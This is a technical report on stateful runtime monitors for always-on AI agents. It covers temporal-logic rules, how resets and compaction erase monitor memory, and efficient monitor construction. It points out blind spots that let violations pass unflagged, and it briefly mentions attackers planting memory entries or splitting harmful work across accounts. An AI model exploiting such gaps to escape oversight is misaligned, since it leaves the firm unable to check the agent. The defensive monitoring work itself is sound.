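# Stateful monitors for AI agents that run without clear episode boundaries

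## What a monitor remembers and what a reset erases

An AI agent is a language model that works by calling tools, such as an email account, a file store or a payment card, one after another. A monitor is a program that reads a record of this activity step by step and reports when the agent breaks a rule. Computer scientists have worked on this technique under the name "runtime verification" since a workshop in 2001, and NASA researchers built some of the early tools to make software for spacecraft and rovers more reliable. A monitor checks only the current run, so it can't prove anything about other runs the system might have produced. But it doesn't require a mathematical model of the system, which is a real advantage when the system is a language model.

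An event is a recorded tool call, message or approval, together with its data and time. The trace is the sequence of events that the monitor receives. Because a trace may never end, the monitor has to give verdicts along the way. Each verdict is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", which means that the events received so far are not enough to decide.

A monitor can enforce some rules by checking each event on its own. If the agent must never put a card number in an email, the monitor can inspect each outgoing email and then discard it. Other rules depend on earlier events. In a standard example from Java programming, a program must check whether a list has another item before fetching one. To judge a fetch, the monitor must have stored the result of the last check. Everything a monitor keeps from past events to judge later ones is its monitor state. The state is sufficient if any two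 histories that produce the same state also require the same verdicts on whatever happens next.

A reset returns the monitor state to its starting value, whatever has happened. In the Java example, a reset is harmless once the program has finished with the list, because no later fetch can involve that list. An agent's later actions can still involve the same people, bank balances and promises, so a monitor that tracks these has no equally safe time to reset.

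### An assistant with four rules

Take an assistant agent that runs the office of a small firm. It answers mail, files documents, orders supplies and looks after the customer list, and it does so for months. The firm restarts it every night. Four rules apply to it:

- R1: Delete an item only if the user has approved its deletion and has not revoked the approval.
- R2: Spend at most $500 in any 30 days.
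- R3: Never message a contact who has opted out.
- R4: Carry out every erasure request (a person's request that the firm delete their data) within 30 days.

All four depend on the past, in different ways. For R1, the monitor must track which approvals are in force at the moment of deletion, and a revocation cancels an earlier approval. R2 covers any 30 days rather than a calendar month, so $400 on January 28 and $400 on February 3 break it. The monitor has to store each payment with its date rather than just a running total, because payments drop out of the sum after 30 days. R3 needs a list of contacts, and a name can stay on that list for years.

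The agent breaks R4 by failing to act, whereas it breaks the other three rules through actions that the monitor can react to. Under R4, a request creates an obligation, a duty that a later event must discharge. If that event never comes, the violation can be detected only by the passage of time, so a monitor for R4 needs a list of open requests and a way to track time.

### Where the episode comes from

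Clearing a monitor at the end of every conversation makes sense if every conversation is an episode. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In an episodic task, the program's interaction with its environment divides naturally into separate episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, and the environment then returns to a standard starting state or one drawn from a fixed distribution. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. In a continuing task, the interaction goes on without limit, as it does for a controller in an industrial plant or a robot with a long working life.

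Researchers needed the distinction because total reward works as a goal in an episodic task, which ends, but can be infinite in a continuing one. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2, so the totals give no way to prefer the second. The usual fix is discounting, which makes a reward count for less the further in the future it is. If each further step multiplies the value by 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A monitor can't discount everything by its distance in time, because under R3 an opt-out from two years ago is as binding as one from yesterday.

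Whether a task has episodes is partly the modeller's choice. In a standard exercise, a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. The modeller can treat each attempt as an episode, or treat all the attempts as one continuing task with a penalty for every fall. But the attempts can be treated as episodes only because the pole is returned to vertical after each fall and nothing from the failed attempt carries over.

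A session is one bounded stretch of interaction with an agent, usually one conversation or one run of its process. The software determines where a session ends. A session is also an episode only if nothing in it affects what comes later, and in the office nearly everything does. The nightly restart returns the assistant's process to its starting state, but it doesn't reverse payments or recall emails the assistant has already sent.

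### Why deployed agents lack clean episodes

Language-model agents usually work in episodes, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works. The agent receives a task, calls its tools, delivers a result and resets. This design is appealing because earlier tasks don't affect later ones, so a designer need only check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Those checks are not enough for always-on agents, which the survey defines by lasting state rather than uninterrupted running. For example, a support agent that carries one customer's case across many sessions and several human operators is always-on, even if it sits idle for most of the day.

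The episodic safety argument is weaker than this contrast suggests, because it can fail for an agent that stores nothing. Suppose the assistant loses its memory every night and spends $400 every morning. Each day's spending looks fine by itself, but the assistant breaks R2 on the second morning. The firm's bank account still reflects the first day's spending, even though the assistant has forgotten it. So a monitor for R2 needs memory whether or not the agent has any.

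One reason boundaries are harder to find in current deployments is that tasks are large. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses task size as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model would complete half the time. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at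 several times faster than people do. Even so, a task that would take an expert 16 hours can involve a great many tool calls, and a nightly restart can easily fall in the middle of it.

Evaluations can have clean episodes because people design them that way. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained, and METR launches six independent runs of each. METR notes that most real work, by contrast, draws on earlier conversations and on familiarity with an existing code base.

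Stored memory connects sessions that appear separate in the process log. The assistant writes notes to itself ("the landlord prefers phone calls") and reads them after the restart. Scheduled jobs carry instructions between sessions in a similar way. If the user asks on Monday for a payment reminder to go out every Tuesday, a session that no person started opens on Tuesday and acts on a request from a session that has closed. Sub-agents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, have their own sessions that open and close while the main one continues. There may be no moment when all of them are finished. Someone with a harmful aim can also spread the work over several accounts, so no single account's trace contains all of it.

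Context compaction creates a break within a session. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software around the model replaces the older part with a short summary, usually written by a language model. The session keeps the same name, but the agent now works from the summary. Forty pages of correspondence might be reduced to "answered customer queries; two invoices outstanding". If one of those customers had asked the firm to stop writing, the agent can no longer see that request.

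A compaction doesn't require any change to the trace, and the rules still apply to the events in it. So a compaction, like a restart, is not a reason to clear the monitor.

### What one night's reset does

In the following 24-hour trace, Dana is a customer. Two monitors check R3, each by keeping a list of contacts who have opted out. One keeps its list indefinitely, and the other clears its list at every nightly restart.

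| Time | Event | Monitor that keeps its list | Monitor cleared each night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:05 | Agent sends Dana a payment reminder | List empty; no violation | List empty; no violation |
| Monday 16:40 | Dana opts out of messages | Adds Dana; no violation | Adds Dana; no violation |
| Tuesday 02:00 | Firm restarts the agent | List still holds Dana | List empty |
| Tuesday 09:05 | Scheduled job: agent sends Dana a reminder | Violation | No violation |

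The second monitor's checking code correctly compares Tuesday's message with its list, but the reset has emptied the list. On the assistant's first day of work, an empty list means that nobody has opted out. After a reset, it means that the monitor has no information about who opted out earlier, so the right verdict on a message to Dana would be "unknown". The monitor's state is the same in both cases, so it returns "no violation" each time.

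Clearing the list weekly would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because an opt-out recorded on the last day of one week would be gone by the first day of the next. Resets also cause errors in the other rules, though not all in the same direction.

| Rule | What the monitor has to keep | Effect of clearing it every night |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Approvals in force | False alarm when the agent deletes an item that the user approved the day before |
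| R2 | Payments of the last 30 days, with dates | The limit becomes $500 a day, or up to $15,000 in 30 days without an alarm |
| R3 | Contacts who have opted out | No alarm for messages to anyone who opted out on an earlier day |
| R4 | Open erasure requests and their deadlines | No alarm for any missed deadline, because no request stays on the list past its first night |

For R1, the monitor keeps a set of permissions, and losing one makes it too strict. For the other three rules it keeps prohibitions, past spending and debts, and losing those makes it too lenient. When R1 raises false alarms, people complain and somebody investigates. Failures on R2, R3 and R4 raise no alarm, so they look the same as an agent behaving well. An operator who judged this monitor by its alarms would probably loosen R1, the one rule that errs on the safe side, and leave the others alone.

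Engineers have practical reasons for clearing monitors, though carelessness may also play a part. A monitor that runs inside the agent's own process loses its state when the process stops, unless someone has arranged to save it. Stored state also takes up space and may contain personal data that the firm would rather not hold. These are good reasons to decide what a monitor should discard and when, but they don't make the end of a session the right time to discard it.

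### The agent's memory and the monitor's memory

The assistant may have its own note that Dana opted out, but the monitor should keep a separate record. The agent's memory helps it decide what to do, and the agent (or the software around it) writes, summarises and rewrites that memory as the work requires. The monitor uses its state to judge what the agent did, and that judgment is worth little if the agent can alter the evidence.

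Ding and colleagues list ways in which an agent's stored memory goes wrong, and most of them would also affect a monitor that relied on that memory. Old entries can override fresh observations because nothing marks them as expired. An attacker can plant an entry during an ordinary interaction, and it can take effect long after the attacker's session has closed. Summaries can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. That last failure bears directly on the four rules. For example, "A few customers prefer not to hear from us" is a fair summary of Monday, but a monitor couldn't use it to enforce R3 because it doesn't identify the customers.

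A monitor avoids these faults if it reads events as they occur and adds Dana's address to a list the agent cannot write to. Compaction does not affect that list, which matters because agents in experiments have lost rules as well as facts when software compacted their context. A monitor that reads the agent's compacted history instead of the original events lacks this protection, because the opt-out may already be missing from that history.

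The monitor is useful when it remembers something the agent has forgotten. If the agent loses track of Dana's request and writes to her anyway, the monitor reports it. If the monitor has lost the request and the agent still has it, the firm is relying on the agent's good conduct with no check on it. A nightly restart that clears both memories is worse than either case, because it removes the check and also makes the mistake more likely. The monitor can store far less than the agent. For this office it needs four lists: approvals, recent payments, opted-out contacts and open erasure requests. It doesn't need details such as the landlord's preference for phone calls.

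## Writing the rules and finding how far back each one looks

A rule written in English can leave unanswered questions that a program has to settle. For example, R3 forbids messages to anyone who has opted out but doesn't specify whether a person can opt back in. Translating a rule into temporal logic forces its author to answer such questions. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, and computer scientists have used it to specify programs since the late 1970s. The translation also shows which past events can affect a verdict, and therefore how a reset affects the rule.

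### The operators

A formula is true or false at a given event in the trace. The simplest formulas describe only the current event. For example, `message(c)` is true if the current event is a message to contact c. Operators let a formula refer to other events in the trace.

| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| always A | A is true at every event in the trace |
| once A | A is true now or was true at some earlier event |
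| A since B | B was true at some event up to now, and A has been true at every event after that one, including the current one |
| once within 30 days A | A was true at some event no more than 30 days ago |
| for every x: A | A is true whichever person, file or other object x stands for |

"Since" is the most useful of these. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) defines it with a time interval. At event i, "A since B" with interval I is true if there is an event j, no later than i, such that B is true at j, the time from j to i lies in I, and A is true at every event after j up to and including i. "Once B" is the special case in which A is always true.

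The assistant meets new contacts every week, so the monitor can't check a rule "for every contact" by looping over a list fixed in advance. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) shows how to monitor such formulas even when a variable like the contact can take infinitely many values. A recent tool, described in *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), picks up new values as they appear in the data. It supports only operators about the past, so it can evaluate each event as soon as it arrives.

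Developers have begun to write policies for AI agents in this notation. *Maris* (2025), which enforces privacy policies on groups of cooperating agents, includes a policy that permits outreach messages only if a database query took place in the last 3,600 seconds. Its syntax table gives "since" the reverse of the usual reading, so anyone who borrows from it should check the order of the operands. R1 needs "no revocation since the approval". With the operands swapped, it would permit every deletion, because the deletion event is itself a moment without a revocation and no approval would have to come before it.

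### The four rules as formulas

R1 becomes:

`always, for every item x: delete(x) → ((not revoke(x)) since approve(x))`

Whenever the agent deletes an item, the user must have approved deleting it and must not have revoked the approval since. The arrow means "if ... then", so events other than deletions satisfy the formula automatically. Under this rule, one approval covers repeated deletions, so if somebody restores the item, the agent may delete it again without asking. A firm that wants to prevent this must make the approval lapse at the first deletion.

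R2 needs one addition. The operators above can express that a payment took place in the last 30 days, but they can't add payments up, so the formula uses a sum:

`always: (sum of payments made within the last 30 days) ≤ $500`

At every event, the payments of the preceding 30 days must total at most $500. This rule only looks back from each event, while R2 covers any 30-day period, but the two are equivalent. If some 30-day period contains more than $500 in payments, all of them fall within the 30 days up to the last one, so the total is over the limit when that last payment happens.

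R3 is the shortest:

`always, for every contact c: message(c) → not (once optout(c))`

The agent may message a contact only if that contact has never opted out, so nobody can opt back in. To allow that, the firm would replace the condition after the arrow with `not ((not optin(c)) since optout(c))`, which blocks messages only to contacts who have opted out and have not opted back in since.

The natural way to write R4 looks forward: after each request, an erasure must follow within 30 days. A monitor can't judge a request by that formula when the request arrives, because the answer lies in the future. Hublet and colleagues take a similar duty, to notify a user within 30 days of processing their data, and express it as a statement about the past. The same pattern works for R4:

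`always, for every person p: not ((not erase(p)) since [more than 30 days ago] request(p))`

No request may be more than 30 days old without an erasure after it. A repeated request doesn't extend the deadline, so if Dana asks on March 1 and again on March 20, the erasure is still due by March 31. The monitor therefore needs only the date of each person's earliest open request. *TEMPORA* (2025) explains the general principle that if a time window sets only a minimum age, it is enough to check the earliest matching event, and if it sets only a maximum age, it is enough to check the latest.

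The backward-looking version of R4 can miss a late erasure because the monitor evaluates it only when an event arrives. Suppose nothing happens between day 29 and day 40, when the erasure itself occurs. At that event "not erase(p)" is false, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the erasure is ten days late. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, discusses a related case in which the only evidence is that no event has occurred, and suggests that a real-time monitor may need timeouts. In the office, the nightly restart is an event in the trace, so the monitor detects an overdue request within a day. For an agent that runs without interruption, the firm would have to add timer events to the trace.

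### How much of the past each rule needs

The ban on card numbers in emails contains no past operator, so the monitor needs only the current event. R2 has a fixed window, so a payment stops mattering after 30 days. R1 and R3 depend on the whole past, because an approval or an opt-out from the assistant's first day can decide today's verdict. R4 creates pending obligations, because a request matters until the agent carries it out, which may take an hour or never happen.

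A rule that looks far back may need little storage. R3 can depend on an event from years ago, but it needs only one yes-or-no entry per contact. R2 looks back only 30 days but needs the date and amount of every payment in that period. The number of contacts and payments can grow without limit, which is a separate problem.

How far back a rule looks also limits how the firm can change it later. Hublet and colleagues ask when a monitor can switch to a new rule using only the state it already has. Shortening a 30-day deadline to 15 days always works, because the monitor is already tracking how long each duty has been open. But a monitor for a rule that nothing can break doesn't need to store anything, so its state can't help with any other rule. By the same reasoning, the firm can't stretch R2's window from 30 days to 60 and get reliable verdicts immediately, because the monitor has already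 discarded the older payments and needs another 30 days to fill the longer window. A firm that introduces R3 in June, after the assistant has been running since January, has the same problem as one that has just reset its monitor, unless it can recover the earlier opt-outs from a log.

### Verdicts on a trace that has not ended

The monitor sees only the beginning of a trace that may go on forever, but some beginnings are enough to decide whether the whole trace satisfies a rule. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) calls a finite trace a bad prefix if every infinite continuation of it breaks the rule, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies the rule. If the agent messages Dana after she has opted out, nothing later can undo the breach of R3, so the trace up to and including that message is a bad prefix. For the rule "the assistant must introduce itself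 to the staff at some point", any finite trace that contains the introduction is a good prefix.

The monitor therefore gives a three-valued verdict, reporting a violation on a bad prefix, satisfaction on a good one, and "unknown" on everything else. A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Even for a monitorable rule, a definite verdict may never come, for instance because the agent behaves well.

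Some reasonable rules fail even this test. One is "every request eventually gets an answer", with no deadline. A request that has waited ten years doesn't violate this rule, because an answer could still arrive. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that a monitor for it never reaches a verdict. If a finite trace is followed only by requests, forever, the rule is broken. If the same trace is followed only by answers, the rule is satisfied, because every earlier request gets one. No finite trace is therefore a good or a bad prefix, and the monitor always outputs "unknown".

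The word "every" makes this worse than it would be for a single request. "This request eventually gets an answer" is monitorable because an answer confirms it, but a monitor can never report that the rule has been broken. For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* that calling a rule "monitorable" gives a developer too little information. They distinguish between rules whose violation a monitor can detect, rules whose satisfaction it can detect, and rules where it can detect both. Without this distinction, a developer may write code to handle an alarm that can never go off.

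R4's deadline fixes the problem. If Dana asks for erasure on March 1 and her data is still there after March 31, no later event can undo the missed deadline, so the trace is already a bad prefix. Every breach of R4 can therefore be detected after a finite time. Bollig proves more generally that any rule consisting of "always" followed by a timed formula about the past is monitorable. The proof assumes that the monitor receives every event with its exact time. It works for a deadline of any length, so even a rule that allowed 100 years for erasure would be monitorable, though useless.

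All four rules begin with "always", so none of them has a good prefix. However many months the assistant has complied with R3, for example, it could still break the rule by messaging Dana tomorrow. On the strict definition, a monitor for these rules can output "violation" or "unknown" but can never report that the agent has satisfied the rule.

The firm mostly wants to know whether each action was allowed, so its monitor can evaluate the part of the formula after "always" separately at each event. That part refers only to the present and the past, so it is already true or false when the event arrives. If it is false, the verdict is "violation". If it is true, the verdict is "no violation", meaning none at this event. The monitor returns "unknown" only when it lacks some of the history it needs.

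Judging each event separately also keeps verdicts informative after a violation. A definite verdict on a whole trace is permanent, as Bollig shows, so after one wrongful message a monitor for the whole of R3 would report "violation" at every later event and give the firm no new information. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, give this as a reason to make monitors resettable. Their reset moves the point from which the monitor evaluates the rule but keeps the history, whereas they say the simple restart in most tools "wipes out the history". Resetting their way at every event produces the event-by-event judgment described above. Wanting fresh verdicts after a violation is therefore a good reason to restart the evaluation, but it doesn't require erasing the monitor's state.

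### What a reset does to each rule

The operation that causes trouble is the one that erases the state. Let u be everything in the trace before such a reset, and v the session after it, with each event keeping its own date. A trace passes if it contains no violation. A monitor that keeps its state judges uv, the two parts in sequence, while a monitor that has lost its state judges v as if nothing had come before. They can disagree in two ways:

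- The reset causes a missed violation if u and v each pass but uv fails.
- The reset causes a false alarm if uv passes but v alone fails.

A rule is reset-safe if neither can happen for any u and v. The term, the test and the derivation below are original to this report but rest on the standard definitions above. The ban on card numbers is reset-safe because the verdict on each email depends only on that email.

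The formulas show why a reset makes R1 too strict and the other three rules too lenient. Immediately after a reset, "once" and "since" are false unless the current event makes them true. R1 permits a deletion only if its "since" is true. R3 and R4 negate their past operators, so they are satisfied when those operators are false. R2 caps a sum that the reset returns to zero.

| Rule | Before the reset (u) | Next session (v) | v alone | uv | Result |
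|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card numbers in emails | Any trace that passes | Agent sends an email without a card number | Passes | Passes | Reset-safe |
| R1 | User approves deletion of a file | Agent deletes the file | Fails | Passes | False alarm |
| R2 | Agent spends $400 | Agent spends $400 the next day | Passes | Fails | Missed violation |
| R3 | Dana opts out | Agent messages Dana | Passes | Fails | Missed violation |
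| R4 | Dana requests erasure; 30 days pass | Another day passes without the erasure | Passes | Fails | Missed violation |

For each of the four rules, a reset can cause either missed breaches or false alarms, but not both. If v passes R1 on its own, every deletion in v follows an approval in v that is still in force, and adding u before v doesn't change that. So a reset never hides a breach of R1. If v fails R2, R3 or R4 on its own, it already contains the excessive payments, the wrongful message or the overdue request, and no earlier event can undo the breach. So a reset never causes a false alarm on these three rules.

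With other rules, a reset can cause both false alarms and missed violations. Suppose the agent may message only people who have subscribed at some point and have never complained. If Ed subscribes before the reset and the agent messages him afterwards, the monitor raises a false alarm. If Ed complains before the reset and subscribes after it, the monitor misses the violation when the agent messages him.

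Under R2, each reset within a 30-day window lets at most another $500 through, so a single reset raises the effective limit only to $1,000.

The damage from a single reset also lasts longer for some rules than for others. R2 recovers by itself after 30 days without another reset, because the monitor has then recorded every payment in the window. R1 recovers item by item, as the user approves deletions again. R4 works for requests that arrive after the reset, but the monitor will never report those already open when it happened. R3 doesn't recover for Dana unless she opts out a second time.

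Recovery under R2 requires a gap between resets longer than the window, and nightly resets never leave one. But under a rule that looks back only one hour, a reset at 02:00 does no harm if nothing relevant to the rule has happened since 01:00.

A monitor cleared every night correctly enforces a different set of rules, under which an approval or an opt-out expires at the next restart. The firm might accept this change to R1, and could write it into the formula by requiring that neither a revocation nor a restart has happened since the approval. R1 would then be reset-safe as long as the firm clears the monitor only at restarts, but users would have to repeat any approval the agent hasn't used by the end of the day. The same change to R3 would let the assistant write to Dana again the morning after she asked it to stop.

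## Building a monitor whose memory does not grow with the trace

A monitor can check formulas about the past without saving the whole trace. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) describes a method whose memory and work per event depend on the size of the formula and not on the length of the trace. A monitor that saved the trace and re-evaluated every formula from the beginning at each event would also give correct verdicts, but each would take longer than the last. By the millionth event, it would have read events about 500 billion times.

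### The past-time algorithm

The method computes a past operator's value at each event from its value at the previous event and what is true now. "Once A" is true now if A is true now or if "once A" was true at the previous event. "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was true at the previous event.

For a single file, the part of R1 after "always" has six subformulas, counting the whole formula as one of them:

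| Number | Subformula |
|---|---|
| 0 | `delete → ((not revoke) since approve)` |
| 1 | `delete` |
| 2 | `(not revoke) since approve` |
| 3 | `not revoke` |
| 4 | `revoke` |
| 5 | `approve` |

The numbering gives every formula a lower number than its parts. The monitor has two rows of bits, `now` and `pre`, which hold each subformula's value at the current event and at the previous one. When an event arrives, the monitor fills in `now` from bit 5 down to bit 0, so it computes each formula after its parts. It reports a violation if bit 0 is false, and then copies `now` into `pre`.

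Only one of the six calculations uses the previous row:

`now[2] = now[5] or (now[3] and pre[2])`

The bit is true if an approval arrives now, or if it was already true and no revocation arrives. Two rows of six make 12 bits, but the monitor has to carry only `pre[2]` from one event to the next. Havelund and Roşu show that, in general, one stored bit per temporal operator is enough. Their example has nine subformulas and needs three stored bits instead of 18.

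The next table follows this bit through six events, once without a reset and once with a reset after the third event.

| | Event | Bit, no reset | Verdict | Bit, with reset | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the file | 0 | No violation | 0 | No violation |
| 2 | User approves its deletion | 1 | No violation | 1 | No violation |
| 3 | Agent emails a copy to the accountant | 1 | No violation | 1 | No violation |
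| | *Reset* | 1 | | 0 | |
| 4 | Agent deletes the file | 1 | No violation | 0 | Violation (false alarm) |
| 5 | User restores the file, revoking the approval | 0 | No violation | 0 | No violation |
| 6 | Agent deletes the file again | 0 | Violation | 0 | Violation |

Losing one bit causes the false alarm at event 4. The two monitors agree again from event 5, because a revocation sets the bit to 0 whatever its previous value. A new approval would also have made them agree, by setting the bit to 1, but no other kind of event removes the difference.

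A monitor has no previous values at its first event, so its designer has to choose some. Havelund and Roşu assume that whatever holds at the first event had always held, which they call the "best guess" for a monitor that may start at any moment. This guess can be wrong after a reset. Suppose a rule applies when a burglar alarm switches from off to on, and the alarm turns on while the monitor is restarting. If the monitor has lost its state, it will treat the alarm as having always been on and miss the switch.

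The bit operations take very little computation. Havelund and Roşu expected most of the work to be in establishing basic facts, such as whether an event counts as an approval, so they rearranged the calculation to skip checks that can't affect the result. This could save a lot of computation when monitoring an agent, because recognising an opt-out in a free-text email may require a call to a language model. Once Dana has opted out under R3, the monitor doesn't have to check her later emails for another opt-out.

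### From a formula about the future to an automaton

Rewriting R4 turned a rule about the future into one about the past. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, proved that every safety property, meaning every rule whose violations all show up after finitely many events, can in principle be expressed as "always" followed by a condition on the past. That condition may be impractical to check, because Roşu also proved that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard.

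If a rule uses future operators, a tool can translate the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. The monitor has to store only its current state. Bauer outlines the usual construction, in which the tool first builds two nondeterministic automata, one that accepts every infinite trace satisfying the rule and one that accepts every infinite trace breaking it. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same event, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices meets its acceptance condition.

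The right choice in a nondeterministic automaton can depend on events that a running monitor hasn't received yet, so the tool then makes the automata deterministic. Each state of a deterministic automaton represents the set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in after the events so far. Each state of the finished monitor has a verdict.

Both steps can make the number of states grow exponentially. If a formula of size 5 produces a nondeterministic automaton with 2^5 = 32 states, those states have 2^32 subsets, about 4.3 billion. The deterministic version may need a state for each subset. The worst case for a formula of size n is therefore around 2^(2^n) states, which is the double exponential.

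The second step can greatly increase the number of states. Suppose a monitor must report any payment followed exactly ten events later by a refund. A nondeterministic automaton needs only about a dozen states, because it can pick a payment and count ten events from there. A deterministic automaton must track which of the last ten events were payments, so it needs a state for each of the 1,024 possibilities.

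Many useful rules need monitors far smaller than the worst case, and Bauer's example monitors are small. But when a deterministic monitor is large, a better construction may not help, because the procedure in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) already produces the smallest deterministic monitor for a formula.

An automaton built this way may also check a slightly weaker rule than its author wrote. In an example from the documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, a traffic light must stay red after a button press until it turns green. No finite trace can show that the light will never turn green, so the monitor in effect allows it to stay red forever, which the original rule forbids.

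### Twenty facts and a million states

A monitor may need very little storage even if its automaton has many states. Suppose the office's rules depend on 20 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the last backup succeeded and whether the accountant is on leave. The monitor can store these facts in 20 bits, but an automaton with a separate state for every combination has up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. If there are 40 kinds of event, one to switch each fact on and one to switch it off, the table of next states has about 42 million entries and takes up about 168 megabytes at four bytes per entry.

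The monitor can avoid this table by computing each state only when the trace reaches it. For the 20 facts, it keeps the current bits and updates them with each event, as the past-time algorithm does. Similarly, for a nondeterministic automaton with 32 states, it stores only the current set of states, which takes 32 bits, instead of listing all 4.3 billion possible sets. If the developer has first removed every state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied, an empty set means a violation.

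Building states on demand avoids the second exponential but not the first. If the nondeterministic automaton is too big to build, the monitor can't track a set of its states. Some programs also cache each state they compute. The cache stays small only if the trace keeps returning to the same states, and over several months an agent may produce more and more new ones. The program can safely delete cached states because it can recompute them, but it has to keep the current state, which depends on events the monitor no longer has.

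A fully built automaton needs only one table lookup per event, which is an advantage when speed matters more than memory. In *Optimized Temporal Monitors for SystemC*, Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi focused on reducing runtime overhead instead of monitor size for models written in SystemC, a modelling language based on C++. A developer can also search the finished automaton for states from which no definite verdict is reachable, to find out before deployment whether the monitor could get stuck on "unknown". Bauer showed that a program can do this check without building the deterministic automaton, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

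### Storing a time window

How much the monitor must store for a time window depends on the rule. To check "the user has consented in the last 24 hours", it needs to store only the timestamp of the latest consent.

To enforce a limit of k actions in a time window, a monitor needs only the latest k timestamps, however long the window is. For "at most three actuations in any six hours", where an actuation is a command to a physical device, it stores three. Suppose an assistant has unlocked an office door at 08:00, 10:00 and 13:00. Unlocking it again at 13:30 would break the rule, because the oldest of the three timestamps is only five and a half hours old. At 14:30 the command would be allowed, and 14:30 would replace 08:00 in the list. If the monitor blocks the 13:30 command instead of just reporting it, it shouldn't store that timestamp, because the door was never unlocked.

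Some rules don't allow this shortcut. If a confirmation must follow every approval after exactly one hour, the monitor has to store the time of every approval in the last hour. When time is measured as a real number, an hour can contain any number of approvals. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019), in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, explain that researchers therefore often assume a maximum number of events per unit of time. This is realistic for a software agent, since an assistant restricted to ten tool calls per second can't make more than 36,000 in an hour. Ho and colleagues' method combines the two routes described above. It evaluates the parts of the formula that have bounded time windows step by step, much as the past-time algorithm does, and passes the results to a finite automaton that handles the rest.

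If time advances in fixed steps, the length of the window limits how much memory the monitor needs. Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, store the relevant moments as intervals and merge neighbouring ones. The remaining intervals must have gaps between them, so a window of b steps can hold at most about b/2 intervals. For a 30-day window in one-minute steps, the limit is about 21,600 intervals per operator, and the monitor can reserve all this memory when it starts. Actual use in their experiments stayed well below the limit.

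For R2, the exact method keeps a list of dated payments and a running total, adding each new payment and subtracting it when it turns 30 days old. If the monitor also blocks any payment that would take the total over $500, the list can hold at most 50,000 payments, because the smallest payment is one cent.

A cheaper method keeps one total, or bucket, per calendar day. At 15:00 on March 31, the 30-day window begins at 15:00 on March 1, so it includes only part of March 1. The monitor can count that whole day or leave it out, and either choice can give a wrong verdict:

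| First payment | Second payment | Exact list | 31 daily totals (March 1 included) | 30 daily totals (March 1 left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, March 1, 09:00 | $250, March 31, 15:00 | No violation | Violation (false alarm) | No violation |
| $300, March 1, 15:00 | $250, March 31, 09:00 | Violation | Violation | No violation (missed) |

The monitor can also calculate both sums. If neither is above $500, there is no violation, and if both are, there is one. If only one is above $500, the monitor should report "unknown" until someone checks the payment log. Hourly buckets would shrink the uncertain part to an hour, but the monitor would have to keep 721 totals. The firm could also define R2 over 30 consecutive calendar days, which would make 30 daily totals exact. For an office that makes a few payments a day, the exact list is the better choice because it is short. Buckets become worthwhile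 when there are thousands of payments an hour.

### Policies inside an operating-system kernel

A monitor that runs inside an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to files, networks and processes, must use a fixed amount of memory. Linux lets users run small programs in its kernel through eBPF, but it rejects any program that might loop forever, and the programs can't request more memory as they run. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, which translates policies about past events into monitors that satisfy these restrictions.

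One of BPFence's policies targets an attacker who reads a secret login key, uses it to connect to another machine and then runs a command. Each step is ordinary by itself. BPFence stores one flag for "has read a key" and another for "has then connected", and kills the process if it tries to run a command when the second flag is set. The monitor keeps separate flags for each process or container the policy covers, and the monitor's size grows only in proportion to the length of the policy.

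BPFence works on requests to the kernel instead of emails and approvals, but its storage would suit some of the office's rules better than others. Its core language has flags that stay set once they are set. R3 needs exactly one such flag for a single contact. R1 doesn't fit the core language because a revocation couldn't clear the flag. BPFence can count events in a sliding window, but it can't yet add up amounts, which R2 requires.

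R4 resembles BPFence's deadline clauses, which require one event to follow another within a given time. The monitor stores open deadlines in a table of fixed size. If the table is full when a new deadline arrives, the monitor deletes the least recently used entry and can no longer detect whether that deadline is missed. Galletta states that the monitor follows the formal meaning of the policy as long as all open deadlines fit. But the published pseudocode stores only one deadline per clause for each process or container, and a second trigger overwrites the first. If Dana asked for erasure on March 1 and again on March 20, a monitor built this way would lose the March 31 deadline for the first request.

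Process-level flags also disappear when the process ends. Linux reuses process numbers, so a new process could otherwise inherit the flags of an unrelated one. For the office assistant, this would reset the flags at every nightly restart.

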